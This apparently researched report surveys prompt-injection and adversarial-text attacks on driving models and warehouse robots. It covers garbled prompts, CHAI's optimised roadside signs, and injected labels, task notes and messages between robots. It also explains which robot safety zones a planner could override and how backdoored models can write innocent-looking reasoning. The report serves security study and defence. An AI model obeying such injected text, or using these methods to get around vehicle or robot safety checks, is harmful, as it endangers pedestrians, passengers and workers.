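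The open-loop test used 195 recorded samples. The researchers tried up to 100 garbled prompts on each and counted a success if any of them added more than a metre to the average error of the predicted path. They succeeded on 33.6% of samples with version 1 and 11.5% with version 1.5. Longer prompts were more vulnerable, presumably because they had more text to garble. On version 1, the success rate rose from 15.4% for 12-token prompts to 53.0% for 51-token prompts.

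The closed-loop test, on 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, was closer to real use. Each time the simulator called the model, the researchers garbled the text once at random, without searching for a change that would work. They reported that the attack on the trajectory succeeded in 72% of clips with version 1 and 48% with version 1.5.

At each moment the researchers measured how far the car was from its position in the recorded drive, then subtracted the same distance for a run with clean text. An attack on a clip counted as a success if this excess deviation stayed above half a metre for at least four consecutive steps. The distance can lie along the road as well as across it. At 50 km/h a car covers half a metre in under four hundredths of a second, so braking slightly early may count as a success for the attacker even if the car stays in its lane.

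With a threshold of three metres, the figures fall to 32% and 20%, which is still too high for a car whose instructions were at worst misspelled. It would also help to know how often two clean runs of the same clip differ by this much, because subtracting one clean run does not remove all the random variation between runs.

Crashes were much rarer than deviations. Teymoorianfard and colleagues counted about three or four additional collisions with version 1, or 6% to 8% of the 50 clips. The 72% figure is not a crash rate, and reading it as one would overstate crashes roughly tenfold. For version 1.5, their analysis of the moments before incidents lists no collisions, but it includes two clips of driving in the wrong lane and two in which the car left the road. With version 1.5, the car often left the road with clean text too, and did so less often in some runs with garbled text.

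The researchers also tested a simple defence, a text normaliser that converts everything to lower case, strips out symbols and extra spaces, replaces each misspelt word with the closest match in a small fixed vocabulary, and then restores basic formatting. It uses ordinary rules, not a language model, so it adds almost no delay. In the open-loop test on version 1, the normaliser cut the success rate for changing the reasoning as a whole from 83.6% to 42.8%.

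A reduction by half leaves much of the problem in place, and the test did not include an attacker who knows the rules and works around them. The normaliser also does nothing about correctly spelt malicious orders or anything the cameras capture. Its small vocabulary would probably cause trouble for real passengers, who use street names and unexpected words. Replacing each unfamiliar word with the closest one in the vocabulary could also change an instruction. A default prompt can be protected more easily by storing the approved text in the car and never accepting it from outside.

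### Stated reasoning and the path driven

Alpamayo's written reasoning is supposed to explain its driving, for example by stating that the car is slowing to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the reasoning and the driving when the model was given garbled text. Large changes in the reasoning often came with little change in the path, and some large changes in the path came with nearly the same reasoning. The parts of the reasoning did change together, so the text remained coherent even when it was a poor guide to what the car would do.

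The collision figures also show that corrupting the model's explanation does not necessarily give an attacker any control over the car. On version 1, open-loop attacks that changed the meaning of the reasoning lowered the predicted collision rate by between half a point and 1.4 points, while attacks that changed the trajectory raised it by 5.8 points.

A correlation between reasoning and path under garbled text is only indirect evidence that the reasoning produces the path, because the garbling may affect each separately. A stronger test removes one input and measures the effect on the plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) applied this test to models that reason in words before planning. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only a little, but removing the car's own recent motion and its navigation information caused large drops. The study proposes that the reasoning is a by-product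 of training and does not produce the plan.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hypothetical changes to a scene, such as a green light turning red. It compared the models' answers about what would follow with the trajectories they predicted under the same change. Across models, the accuracy of the answers was statistically uncorrelated with the accuracy of the trajectories. Given a stated change, most models either overreacted or kept to the path they had predicted for the original scene.

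One cause is that some designs produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual information without making the trajectory depend on the text, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). This saves time, since writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Attackers can also lengthen the delay from written reasoning. Garbled prompts at least doubled the length of version 1's reasoning in 24.8% of open-loop samples, and response time grew in proportion.

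A harmless explanation is therefore poor evidence of a harmless path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites work in which models with a planted backdoor acted on it while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Developers can try to train a model so that its reasoning and path agree, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithful reasoning to the usual reward for an accurate trajectory. To check whether the training worked, they need to intervene on the model directly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object that the model's reasoning had identified from the image, then checks whether the reasoning and the path change.

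### Why Alpamayo ignored orders that diverted other models

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave Alpamayo correctly spelt malicious text, some of it blatant and some plausible, with almost no effect. The average error of the predicted path was between 0.84 and 0.88 metres, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres for neutral text. When the researchers garbled the malicious text, it changed the trajectory in 35% of samples, compared with 33.6% for garbled neutral text. The changes therefore came mostly from the garbled spelling and hardly at all from the malicious meaning, the reverse of what one would expect from a model that understood the order and declined it.

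*Language2Drive* helps to explain this because it tested both Alpamayo 1.5 and LMDrive on legitimate requests. Its central test runs the same scene twice with conflicting but safe instructions, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left will carry out one instruction in that pair even if the instructions have no effect on it. In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 carried out 8.1% of individual instructions and both instructions in a pair in only 2 of 192 attempts. LMDrive carried out 12.2% of individual instructions and never completed a pair.

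In simulated scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 was given 30 pairs of opposite instructions. It never collided or left the road in the 60 runs, but it did not carry out both instructions in any pair. Its paths under opposite instructions were typically 15 centimetres apart. It appears to ignore malicious text largely because it ignores most text, including legitimate passenger requests.

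If LMDrive rarely follows legitimate instructions, as its poor result in *Language2Drive* suggests, some of its collapse in ICR-Drive may have been confusion rather than obedience. But ICR-Drive used the benchmark that came with LMDrive, while many of the scenes in *Language2Drive* were on new maps and the scoring was strict. Older evidence also suggests that LMDrive responds to words. When Shao and colleagues added spoken-style warnings about hazards, one version's red-light violations fell from 0.92 to 0.50 per kilometre and its collisions with other vehicles fell from 0.33 to 0.17.

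None of these studies tested why the models differ, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely one is that they were trained differently. Shao and colleagues cut recorded drives into about 64,000 clips and labelled each with an instruction that matched what the driver had done. A model trained on such data can learn that the word "left" predicts a left turn. If Alpamayo saw nearly the same default prompt throughout training, it would have learned nothing from the prompt's content. It would also have seen few misspelt versions, so these could be unfamiliar inputs to the network. That would explain why the model is sensitive to the prompt's spelling but not its meaning.

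The interface may also matter. LangAuto supplies the route only in words, so a model given a false instruction has no correct one to fall back on. Alpamayo receives the car's recent motion, which predicts the next few seconds well on most roads. The results in *More Than Meets the Eye?* suggest that planners rely heavily on this input. If so, a contrary instruction would have to outweigh strong evidence that the car is continuing along its lane.

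Differences in measurement could explain part of the disagreement. In ICR-Drive, a wrong turn could take the car off its route and end the run, so obeying one instruction could lose most of the score. The test of clean malicious text was open-loop and reported the minimum displacement error, which by convention is the error of the best of several paths the model proposes. A model could propose one dangerous path and several normal ones without affecting that figure. Averaging over many samples could also hide a few scenes in which the instruction worked.

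If Alpamayo's training explains why instructions have little effect on it, that limited effect offers no lasting protection. A carmaker that sells cars with spoken commands has to let words influence the trajectory, which lets an attacker's words influence it too. The model could then follow orders like those in Xie and colleagues' closed-loop attack tests, such as speeding up while a pedestrian is crossing.

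A fairer comparison would test both kinds of model in closed loop at the same junctions, giving each the correct instruction, a plain contrary one, and the contrary one with a claim of authority. If the plain contrary instruction diverts the car as often as the one claiming authority, the model is following instructions as designed, and the developer has to control who may give them. If only the version claiming authority diverts the car, the fault is in the model's training. The test would also need some junctions where the contrary turn is blocked or dangerous, because a car that takes every legal turn on request may still refuse one that would cause a crash.

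## Instructions written on signs and objects in the road scene

Text in the street reaches a driving model through its cameras, so an attacker can use a sign without any contact with the car or its passengers. In CHAI, the main study of such signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's manoeuvre on about 2% of road photographs without a sign and on 82% with one. This result comes from photographs, and how far it applies to a moving car depends on how the car's other systems turn the model's answer into movement.

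### From camera image to driving decision

In a vision-language model, an image encoder converts the camera frame into lists of numbers, in the same form that the language model uses for words. The numbers for a picture of a bus are close to those for the word "bus". The model converts the developer's written prompt in a similar way. The language model then processes both together and writes an answer, which other software matches to a manoeuvre such as braking or turning left.

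Burbano and colleagues, who developed CHAI, give a formula that amounts to y = L(V(I), T(p)), where I is the image, p is the prompt, V and T convert them into numbers, L is the language model and y is its answer. The formula has no term for where information came from, so words on a poster reach L in the same form as words in the prompt. NIST traces indirect prompt injection to this mixing of instructions and data.

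Image encoders respond strongly to writing. CLIP, a widely used encoder, was trained to match pictures to captions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes an early finding that CLIP will classify an object according to the words on a handwritten label attached to it. Later research traced this to a few components near the end of the encoder, which copy information about text into the encoder's summary of the whole image. Misleading text in real photographs cut accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models.

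The shared representation also helps predict which text will work. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) measured the distance in that representation between a text and an image of it. The smaller the distance, the more often the attack succeeded, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The study used harmful requests drawn as images, not road signs, but it suggests that an attacker first needs text that the encoder can read clearly.

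### How CHAI finds a sign that works

Burbano and colleagues presented CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) at SaTML 2026, a conference on the security of machine learning. They assume an attacker who knows the car's task and the prompt its developers wrote. The attacker can send images to the model and see its answers, but cannot inspect its internals. Because the attacker doesn't know which frame the camera will capture, CHAI searches for one sign that works across many images.

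The search looks for the wording and appearance of a single sign that, when added to each photograph, makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on as many photographs as possible. Trying every phrase in every colour would take far too long, so the search has two stages.

In the first stage, a language model proposes short phrases, software adds each one to the photographs as a plain sign, and the target model responds. The proposing model uses the results to suggest more phrases, much as in PAIR. This produces a short list. The second stage searches over these phrases and the sign's colours together. It tries a sample of combinations, shifts the next sample towards those that succeeded, and repeats.

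A sign's wording matters more than its appearance. When the aim was to make GPT-4o drive on, phrases from the list succeeded 66% of the time on plain signs and 84% of the time with optimised colours. When a drone had to choose a roof to land on, the colours raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 73%. The researchers don't fully understand why appearance has this effect, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

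The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images and then prompts it for an action. The images came from recorded drives, in scenes where a wrong command could cause a collision. The models tested were GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the attacker's action. The DriveLM rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

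| Test | Model | No sign | CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new photographs | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Small car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Small car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

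InternVL gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time with the sign in view and about a third of the time without it. The sign added 18 percentage points, though the reported spreads of about 15 points on each figure overlap. InternVL was less reliable than GPT-4o without a sign, but the sign had much less effect on it. As a rough guide, the sign changed about a quarter of the InternVL answers that were not already the attacker's, compared with four-fifths for GPT-4o.

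Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability. If they are right, a carmaker that improves a model's ability to read temporary notices may also make the model easier to mislead.

The team ran the small car, a research robot with a front camera, in university corridors. They parked a second robot vehicle directly ahead, so that the correct action was to stop, and put printed signs either on that vehicle or to one side, varying the lighting and the positions. The figures come from photographs taken by the car's camera and count the commands the model issued, not collisions. The trials without an attack had no sign, so they can't show how a harmless sign in the same place would have affected the commands.

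In its written reasoning in this test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as an indication that moving forward was safe. The text worked as false evidence about the scene at least as much as it worked as an order, so a filter that detects only commands could miss similar text.

Other results rest on less evidence. In individual examples, a CHAI sign led GPT-4o to recommend a left turn with a genuine stop sign in view, and signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked. The rain tests and the closed-loop test covered only drones. In the closed-loop test, run in a simulator, the drone chose the safe roof every time without a sign and the hazardous one in 92% of runs with it. There is no equivalent result for a car in traffic.

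### What the other sign studies add

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024), CHAI's main predecessor, tried to make misleading text look as if it belonged in the scene. It used GPT-4o to choose a misleading word and a believable place for it, given an image, a question about the image and the correct answer. An image generator then drew the word in. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, the attack raised GPT-4o's error rate from 47% to 73%. Text pasted in the centre of the picture raised it only to 51%, so most of the increase came from the text's relevance and placement.

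Here too, the baseline error rate matters, because GPT-4o got nearly half the answers wrong even before the attack. ChatGPT rated the altered images 5.4 out of 10 for naturalness, higher than images with pasted text, but the changes were still noticeable. The team also photographed printed versions of its text in real scenes, but in only four cases.

SceneTAP designs new text for each image, which an attacker on a street cannot do for a passing car. In CHAI's tests, when Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each drone-landing image, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 84% of the time on those images but 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many images succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones.

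*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who never queries the target system and doesn't know what its user has asked. The attacker chooses text that a separate open model can read reliably, addresses it to the target by name, and places it where CLIP's attention tends to fall.

In a small trial, four chatbots all followed text addressed to them by name and ignored text addressed to somebody else. Two also followed text that named no one. A developer could therefore gain a little protection by keeping the planner's name private.

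The attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of trials with six models on a small ground vehicle doing navigation tasks. Ling and colleagues counted a trial as a success whenever the reply contained the attacker's target word, and their results tables don't include runs without a sign. Since "stop" was one of the vehicle's normal actions, a model could sometimes have produced a target word without being influenced by the sign. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models repeat what they read than that they make dangerous manoeuvres.

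Its results on physical limits are more useful. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93% with the text one metre away to 36% at five metres, where the other five models' rates were between 5% and 31%. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in just over a third of a second. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, all six models had rates of 31% or below.

Larger signs work from further away, but they may need to be very large. In a simulated city, GPT-4o followed the text 84% of the time when the object carrying it filled 5% of the image, but only 8% of the time when the object filled 3%. The bus-shelter panel that Fernandez and colleagues used for their wordless patches filled 5% to 7% of the camera's width at ten metres from the crossing. A square of that width covers less than 1% of a widescreen frame. However, newer models and sharper cameras will extend the range, and the wordless patches worked at that size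 in simulation.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but newer general-purpose models are evidently still vulnerable to visual prompt injection. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested such models outside driving, and its attacks succeeded in 47% of trials with GPT-5.5, 47% with Opus 4.7 and 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### From laboratory signs to public roads

These results imply that a stranger's printed sign can endanger people on a road only if the car reads signs with a model of this kind, the model's output decides the manoeuvre, no other sensor or brake function intervenes, and the attacker can query a similar model.

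Li Auto and XPeng have put related models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), into customer cars. Li Auto describes a model that first puts the scene into words, which makes it fairly similar to the systems in the experiments. Ling and colleagues write that real-time limits keep large vision-language models in supporting roles and out of safety-critical control, but that is less persuasive now that Li Auto reports about ten outputs a second.

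CHAI's results may not apply to carmakers' models, because CHAI tested general-purpose models, which learned to read almost anything, while a carmaker's model learned mainly to drive. The driving models in *Language2Drive* seldom followed even legitimate instructions in the prompt, so such models may also ignore instructions on a poster. None of these studies put an adversarial sign in front of a production car.

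Many cars also have a separate program for recognising traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial versions commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker trying to hide a sign therefore has to prevent the system from detecting it even once. The same memory could help an attacker trying to make the car register a false sign, since a single mistaken detection might last. An attack's success rate on single images therefore doesn't give its success rate against the car.

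The model decided the manoeuvre on the rented Corolla. *DrivingBench* (2026), the paper on that experiment, notes that most driving tests of language models have either asked questions about recorded scenes or run in simulation. CHAI's DriveLM test is a question-answering test. In a car with the adviser design, the model's wrong answers would be suggestions that an ordinary planner could refuse.

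Chang, Xue and colleagues take this objection further, arguing that CHAI mostly tests whether false text can deceive a model, because it asks what a car should do when a sign is in view. They instead gave models a user's instruction that conflicted with text in the scene and examined the resulting plan. The seven models could read well but often made little use of the visual text, with rates below 10%. Models with better spatial perception responded more to the text, but favoured malicious text over helpful warnings. Much of the gap between this result and CHAI's 82% may therefore come from whether the model already has a clear goal. A car following a planned route usually has one, but the route doesn't determine whether it should wait at a crossing.

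A moving car also queries its model repeatedly. Suppose the car acts only when five answers in a row agree. If each answer independently had an 82% chance of being what the attacker wanted, all five would be what the attacker wanted in 37% of cases. But the same model would be processing images of the same sign, so its errors would tend to occur together. The real figure, which only a closed-loop test could establish, would probably lie between 37% and 82%.

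The assumption that nothing else intervenes is weakest for collisions. Burbano and colleagues describe no separate brake on their small car, but a road car may have an emergency brake that uses radar and does not process text. A second check that uses cameras offers less protection. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle. An attacker could put stripes and text on the same board.

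An emergency brake is also little help if the sign sends the car down the wrong street or makes it stop in a lane with moving traffic. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies another harm, in which text in the scene makes the model reason for too long. The answer may be correct but arrive too late to be useful.

Access to a similar model is probably the easiest condition for an attacker to meet. Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker has the developer's prompt, and point out that companies sometimes publish or leak their prompts. A carmaker's model may accept no outside queries and return no text, which would make CHAI's search much slower, but the attacker could buy the same car and test signs on private land. Ling and colleagues needed no queries, and Fernandez and colleagues' wordless patches kept most of their effect on models they were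 not made for. Burbano and colleagues measured only how well CHAI transferred to new images, so evidence of transfer between models is still missing for signs people can read.

On the cars now sold, a sign is more likely to cause a wrong turn or a needless stop than to make a car hit a pedestrian, because automatic braking may not prevent those errors. The risk of collision grows if a carmaker lets a general-purpose model choose manoeuvres and weakens the separate checks. A sign leaves evidence that anyone can read, unless the attacker uses an electronic display and wipes it afterwards.

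### Defences against text in images

The easiest defence is to instruct the model to treat images as data, not commands. *Repeat-After-Me* tested this defence. It also tested blurring the image by halving its resolution and enlarging it again, and using a second model to extract the text and pass it on separately. No method reduced successful attacks to near zero on all three target models. The attack images were made without any defence in mind, so an attacker who knew which one was in use could well do better.

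Ling and colleagues compared instructions to ignore text with software that finds and covers it, each in a strict and a loose form. Covering all text gave the strongest protection but also removed legitimate signs. Covering only listed keywords preserved more useful text, but attackers can avoid those words.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) uses a more selective method. It finds the text that seems to influence the model's answer, replaces it with two different pieces of irrelevant text, and uses the consistency of the answers to the edited images to decide the final answer. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% on general image questions, which rarely depend on obeying a notice. On a road, the most influential text is often a genuine sign, and replacing it could remove the reason to stop. The extra passes through the model would also add delay.

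*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built specifically for driving models. It greys out suspicious patches, and when it detects noise across the whole image, it adds corrective wording to the prompt. It improved overall scores on a driving benchmark by 4.89%. However, it looks for visual anomalies, so it may miss an instruction on a neatly printed sign.

The defence developed by Chang, Xue and colleagues has the best reported balance between keeping helpful text and blocking misleading text. It separates reading the scene from deciding what to do, and estimates how reliable each piece of visual information is. It kept more than 95% of helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, while six existing defences lost much of the useful text. These results are promising but don't yet apply to traffic, because the main tests covered image editing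 (250 cases) and household tasks (100 cases). The team reports that the defence also worked on a physical robot.

Authentication would let a car trust only signs with a valid digital mark. Burbano and colleagues think this suits closed settings better than public streets, where a car may need to obey unregistered people, such as a worker holding a sign at an accident. A depot or a private road could use authentication sooner.

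Cross-checking against a map needs no new signs. Software can reject text that directs the car the wrong way down a one-way street or gives a speed limit far above the recorded one. None of these studies measured how many attacks such a check would stop. The check would have trouble with genuine temporary signs, which maps often lack, and it would accept a false order to make a legal turn. It also can't help with CHAI's most dangerous case, a sign that encourages the car to drive on at a crossing, because the map shows the road ahead as open even when somebody is walking across it.

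## Warehouse robots and their safety zones

Text on a label can mislead a warehouse robot much as a roadside sign can mislead a car. How much harm follows depends on the limits around the robot. People use "safety zone" for at least four of these limits: the scanner's protective field, a fenced or restricted area, a speed-limited area, and a keep-out zone that exists only on the software map. One command may be enough to send a robot through a keep-out zone, whereas a steel fence will stop it regardless of the command.

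### What enforces each zone

| Zone | What enforces it | Can a planner's command override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective field | A safety-rated laser scanner and the safety controller | No, but a command can send the robot to a place where the field is off |
| Fenced or restricted area | A physical barrier, or only signs and staff training | Not if the barrier can stop the robot; signs and training do not restrain robots |
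| Speed-limited area | Navigation software that reads a limit from the map | Yes, if the planner can edit the map or bypass the navigation software |
| Keep-out zone | Route-planning software that reads the same map | Yes, under the same conditions |

According to MiR (2024), its MiR250, a low wheeled robot, carries up to 250 kg at up to 2.0 m/s. MiR's *Safety functions overview* gives the protective field function, which stops the robot for people, a dangerous failure rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 1.4 million hours. MiR calls a stop that the planner orders an operational stop and separates it from the protective, emergency and manual stops, which the safety controller monitors.

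*Operational Safety*, a chapter of Omron's manual for its HD-1500 robot, requires barriers that can withstand a fully loaded robot at top speed. The chapter uses "restricted zone" for a place with too little clearance, where the robot's sensors cannot protect people and only authorised staff may enter. *Types of Zone*, which describes software from another company, Anscer, uses the same term for an area that robots must avoid. A language model that draws on both documents could confuse the two meanings and apply the wrong rule.

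Speed limits for particular areas usually exist only in software. Clearpath Robotics lets users draw zones on a map and set a maximum speed for each, and Bear Robotics stores the limit as a value in the map data. Any person or program with permission to edit the map can change these limits. The MiR250 also has a safety-rated overspeed stop, but this caps the robot's speed in general and probably doesn't enforce a lower limit for one area, such as walking pace beside a packing station.

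Keep-out zones can fail even without an attacker. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns users not to rely on them for safety, because a robot with a blocked wheel or a wrong estimate of its own position can drive into one. MiR tells users to install physical barriers where there is a drop, such as at a loading dock.

A language-model planner that only names a destination leaves the route planner to find a way around restricted zones, but one that sends wheel speeds directly may bypass the map that marks them. Anscer's restricted zones apply only in automatic operation, so a planner that can switch the robot to manual mode could drive it through any of them.

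### Why the field must follow measured speed

A robot that has to stop keeps moving at full speed while the scanner and safety controller react, and then brakes. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

This example uses round figures of 0.3 seconds for the robot's reaction time and 1.5 m/s² for its deceleration. At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.45 m while reacting and 0.75 m while braking, a total of 1.20 m. At 2.0 m/s, it covers 0.60 m and 1.33 m, a total of 1.93 m. Increasing the speed by a third lengthens the stopping distance by about 60%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

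The protective field has to reach at least that far, so it must grow as the robot speeds up. Suppose the safety controller took the speed from the planner, and the planner reported 1.5 m/s while the robot was moving at 2.0 m/s. The field would then extend only 1.20 m. If somebody stepped into the edge of the field, the robot would cover 0.60 m before the brakes engaged and have only 0.60 m left in which to stop. It would hit the person at about 1.5 m/s, even though the scanner and brakes had worked as designed.

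An attacker or an ordinary fault could cause such a false report. For example, a planner might report the speed it had commanded while the robot was moving faster down a ramp.

Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Kidman (2015), in *How to use laser scanners correctly for machine safety*, argues that whatever selects the scanner's field must meet the same performance level as the stop itself. Otherwise, a very reliable scanner may monitor the wrong area. A language model has no performance level, so its report cannot be part of that selection.

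The usual solution is an encoder, a sensor that measures how fast a wheel turns. SICK's *Safe Motion Control* describes vehicles that switch fields according to the speed an encoder measures. The planner can still command any speed, but the measured speed determines the field. If the speed is undefined, the scanner in SICK's *Operating Instructions S300* (2020) switches off its safety outputs or signals an interrupted field, so the vehicle stops.

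Braking distance depends on the load, the brakes, the condition of the wheels and the direction of travel as well as the measured speed, according to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021). If a heavy load cut the deceleration to 1.0 m/s², the robot in the example would need 2.60 m to stop from 2.0 m/s. MiR promises a stop within the protective field only if the payload, its centre of mass and the floor's friction are within specification. A planner that assigns an overweight load or sends the robot across a wet floor can therefore prevent it from stopping within the field, even without access to the safety controller.

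### Harms that the scanner may not prevent

The scanner largely prevents harm from the most obvious attack, an order to drive at somebody standing in an open aisle, because the robot will stop.

However, the stop does not cancel the order. The MiR250 resumes automatically once the field has been clear for two seconds, so a person who steps aside lets it continue to wherever the attacker sent it. The stop also depends on the scanner detecting the person. A safety scanner covers a single horizontal plane, and MiR warns that its robot cannot reliably detect overhangs above that plane, pallets below it, glass walls or the edge of a loading dock. The protective fields do not account for feet, so the robot may drive over a person's feet. The MiR250's 3D cameras may detect some of these, but they are not part of its safety system.

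In some places, the robot has to work with its field muted. The MiR250 mutes the field while docking, because the scanner would otherwise treat the dock as an obstacle. Muting also lets the robot use narrower passages. With the default settings it needs a corridor 1.45 m wide, but with the field muted and a footprint 600 mm wide it can use a 900 mm corridor, which leaves about 150 mm on each side. Omron treats any space with less than 500 mm of clearance as an operating hazard zone, because a person might not have room to escape being crushed. While the field is muted, a safety-rated monitor stops the MiR250 if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s, which makes an impact less severe but does not prevent one. A planner that can order a robot to dock can therefore bring it close to a person with the field off.

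The scanner also does not prevent harms that involve no collision with the robot's base. For example, the safety controller enforces no rule against parking across a fire exit. If people crowd around the robot to get out, the scanner may detect them in its field and keep the robot from moving away.

Loads create other dangers. *Commissioning*, a chapter of a MiR manual, notes that a robot may try to drive beneath a low fixture outside its sensors' range and hit it with a tall load. MiR's remedy is to mark the place as a forbidden zone on the robot's map. Hard braking could also throw off a badly secured load, so a protective stop might itself be dangerous if the robot has been told to carry such a load quickly through a busy aisle.

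An arm on a mobile robot can reach over the scanner's plane while the base stands still. A scanner that stops the wheels will not stop the arm unless engineers have connected it to do so, and the arm generally needs its own protection. In a keep-out zone, the danger may be a weak floor or a rack close to collapse, and the scanner would not detect either danger in its protective field.

Attackers can also try to stop the robots. Steinberg and Gal found that two different fake hazard alerts worked at least twice as well as the same alert repeated. The models seemed to treat the second alert as confirmation of the first. A scanner cannot prevent these attacks because it can only stop a robot, not keep it moving.

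Harm from changed settings may be the easiest of these to overlook. When the MiR250 has stood still for more than ten seconds, it flashes its lights and sounds a warning before moving. Users can disable these signals in the settings, although MiR tells them not to and warns that doing so voids the robot's certification. Other settings affect how well the cameras detect obstacles above and below the scanner's plane. A planner with access to these settings could make the robot more dangerous even while the scanner worked perfectly.

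### How instructions reach a warehouse robot

The evidence on these routes comes mostly from simulators and text-only tests. Robey and colleagues jailbroke a real wheeled robot, but it was a research machine. None of the studies described here reports an attack on an operating warehouse, and most used general-purpose models in small set-ups.

Adversarial instructions can reach a warehouse robot most directly through the chat window or microphone that staff use to give orders. A microphone also picks up speech from people with no authority over the robot. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, passed synthetic speech through transcription software and found that malicious commands kept their meaning despite transcription errors.

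If the model runs in the cloud, an attacker on the network connection could also alter the sensor data sent to the model or the commands it returns, according to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026). If the commands are altered, the robot could receive a different command even when the model correctly orders a stop, so better training of the model would not prevent the attack.

Order records and item descriptions also carry text, often from suppliers or customers. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) give some idea of why this text may be more dangerous than text on a sign. They put malicious text either in a simulated kitchen robot's task description or among its observations, as if the robot's camera had read a notice. The robot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and they tested each condition five times.

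When the goal was simple (breaking two objects) and the malicious text claimed authority or gave a plausible reason, the text worked about equally well in the task description and among the robot's observations. A harder goal required the robot to pick up a knife, open a microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. The robot completed about 45% of these steps on average when the text was in the task description, compared with 15% when it was among the observations. The task description went to the part of the system that divides work into subtasks, so the malicious goal became part of the plan, whereas the observations went only to the part that chooses the next action.

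A free-text note in a warehouse job is more like the task description than like a sign, so developers should keep such notes out of the field that defines the job, even if the notes come from the company's own database.

An attacker can use labels and signs without access to the company's computers. Dorzhiev simulated a small mobile robot that read text from an object and drove to zone A or zone B. The simulation tested three malicious labels designed to divert the robot from A to B, with 100 runs for each label on each of five models. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and the smallest model, Gemma 3n (about 4 billion), followed all three labels every time. Two other models never followed the plainest label but always followed the two that imitated the formatting of system messages.

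Model size evidently did not predict resistance in this group, but the 100 runs make the results look more precise than they are. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers almost deterministic, so repeating one label 100 times is closer to making one observation than 100. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the result was either 0% or 100%.

The robot also got its commands only from the label, which carried both the legitimate command to go to zone A and the malicious one. In a real warehouse, the management system would normally supply the destination, so the model, or preferably ordinary software, could ignore a destination printed on a box.

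Dorzhiev's proposed filter blocks any text that names two zones. The filter stopped many of the attacks and none of 20 harmless commands, but it would presumably block an order to move a pallet from zone A to zone B.

A robot sent to the wrong destination can cause harm even if it drives safely. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) tested instructions that changed a robot's mission without making any movement unsafe. In one scenario, a hospital robot has to take medicine to one nurse station, and a printed notice redirects all packages to another. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials. The trials used no robot or simulator, so they measured only planning. The changed destinations would not have triggered a robot's scanner, and in a warehouse the same method could send flammable goods to the wrong storage area.

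### Messages between robots

Warehouse robots share data even without language models. *Environment*, from the manual for Omron's LD-60 robot, describes how robots exchange their positions, sizes and planned paths to avoid one another, and warns that this software-based collision avoidance is not safety-rated. With language models, robots also exchange messages written in sentences, which can contain instructions as well as data.

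Robots can influence one another without sending messages if one model plans for all of them. Nagaraja and colleagues tested two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, whose observations went into a single prompt. Bob carried out at least one harmful action in each of the five runs where the malicious text was among Alice's observations, but Alice carried out none when it was among Bob's.

The team attributes this to the model choosing Alice's action before it encounters Bob's text. That seems doubtful, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. The model may instead have tended to give the extra job to the robot listed last. When both robots received the malicious text, Bob carried out about three times as many harmful actions as Alice.

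Inspecting the robot that read the malicious text could miss the attack. In 13 of the 30 multi-robot attack runs, the team also finished its legitimate work, so a supervisor who checked only whether jobs were done would not have noticed the attack. Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread, but the robots were still vulnerable because they shared a memory and a task list.

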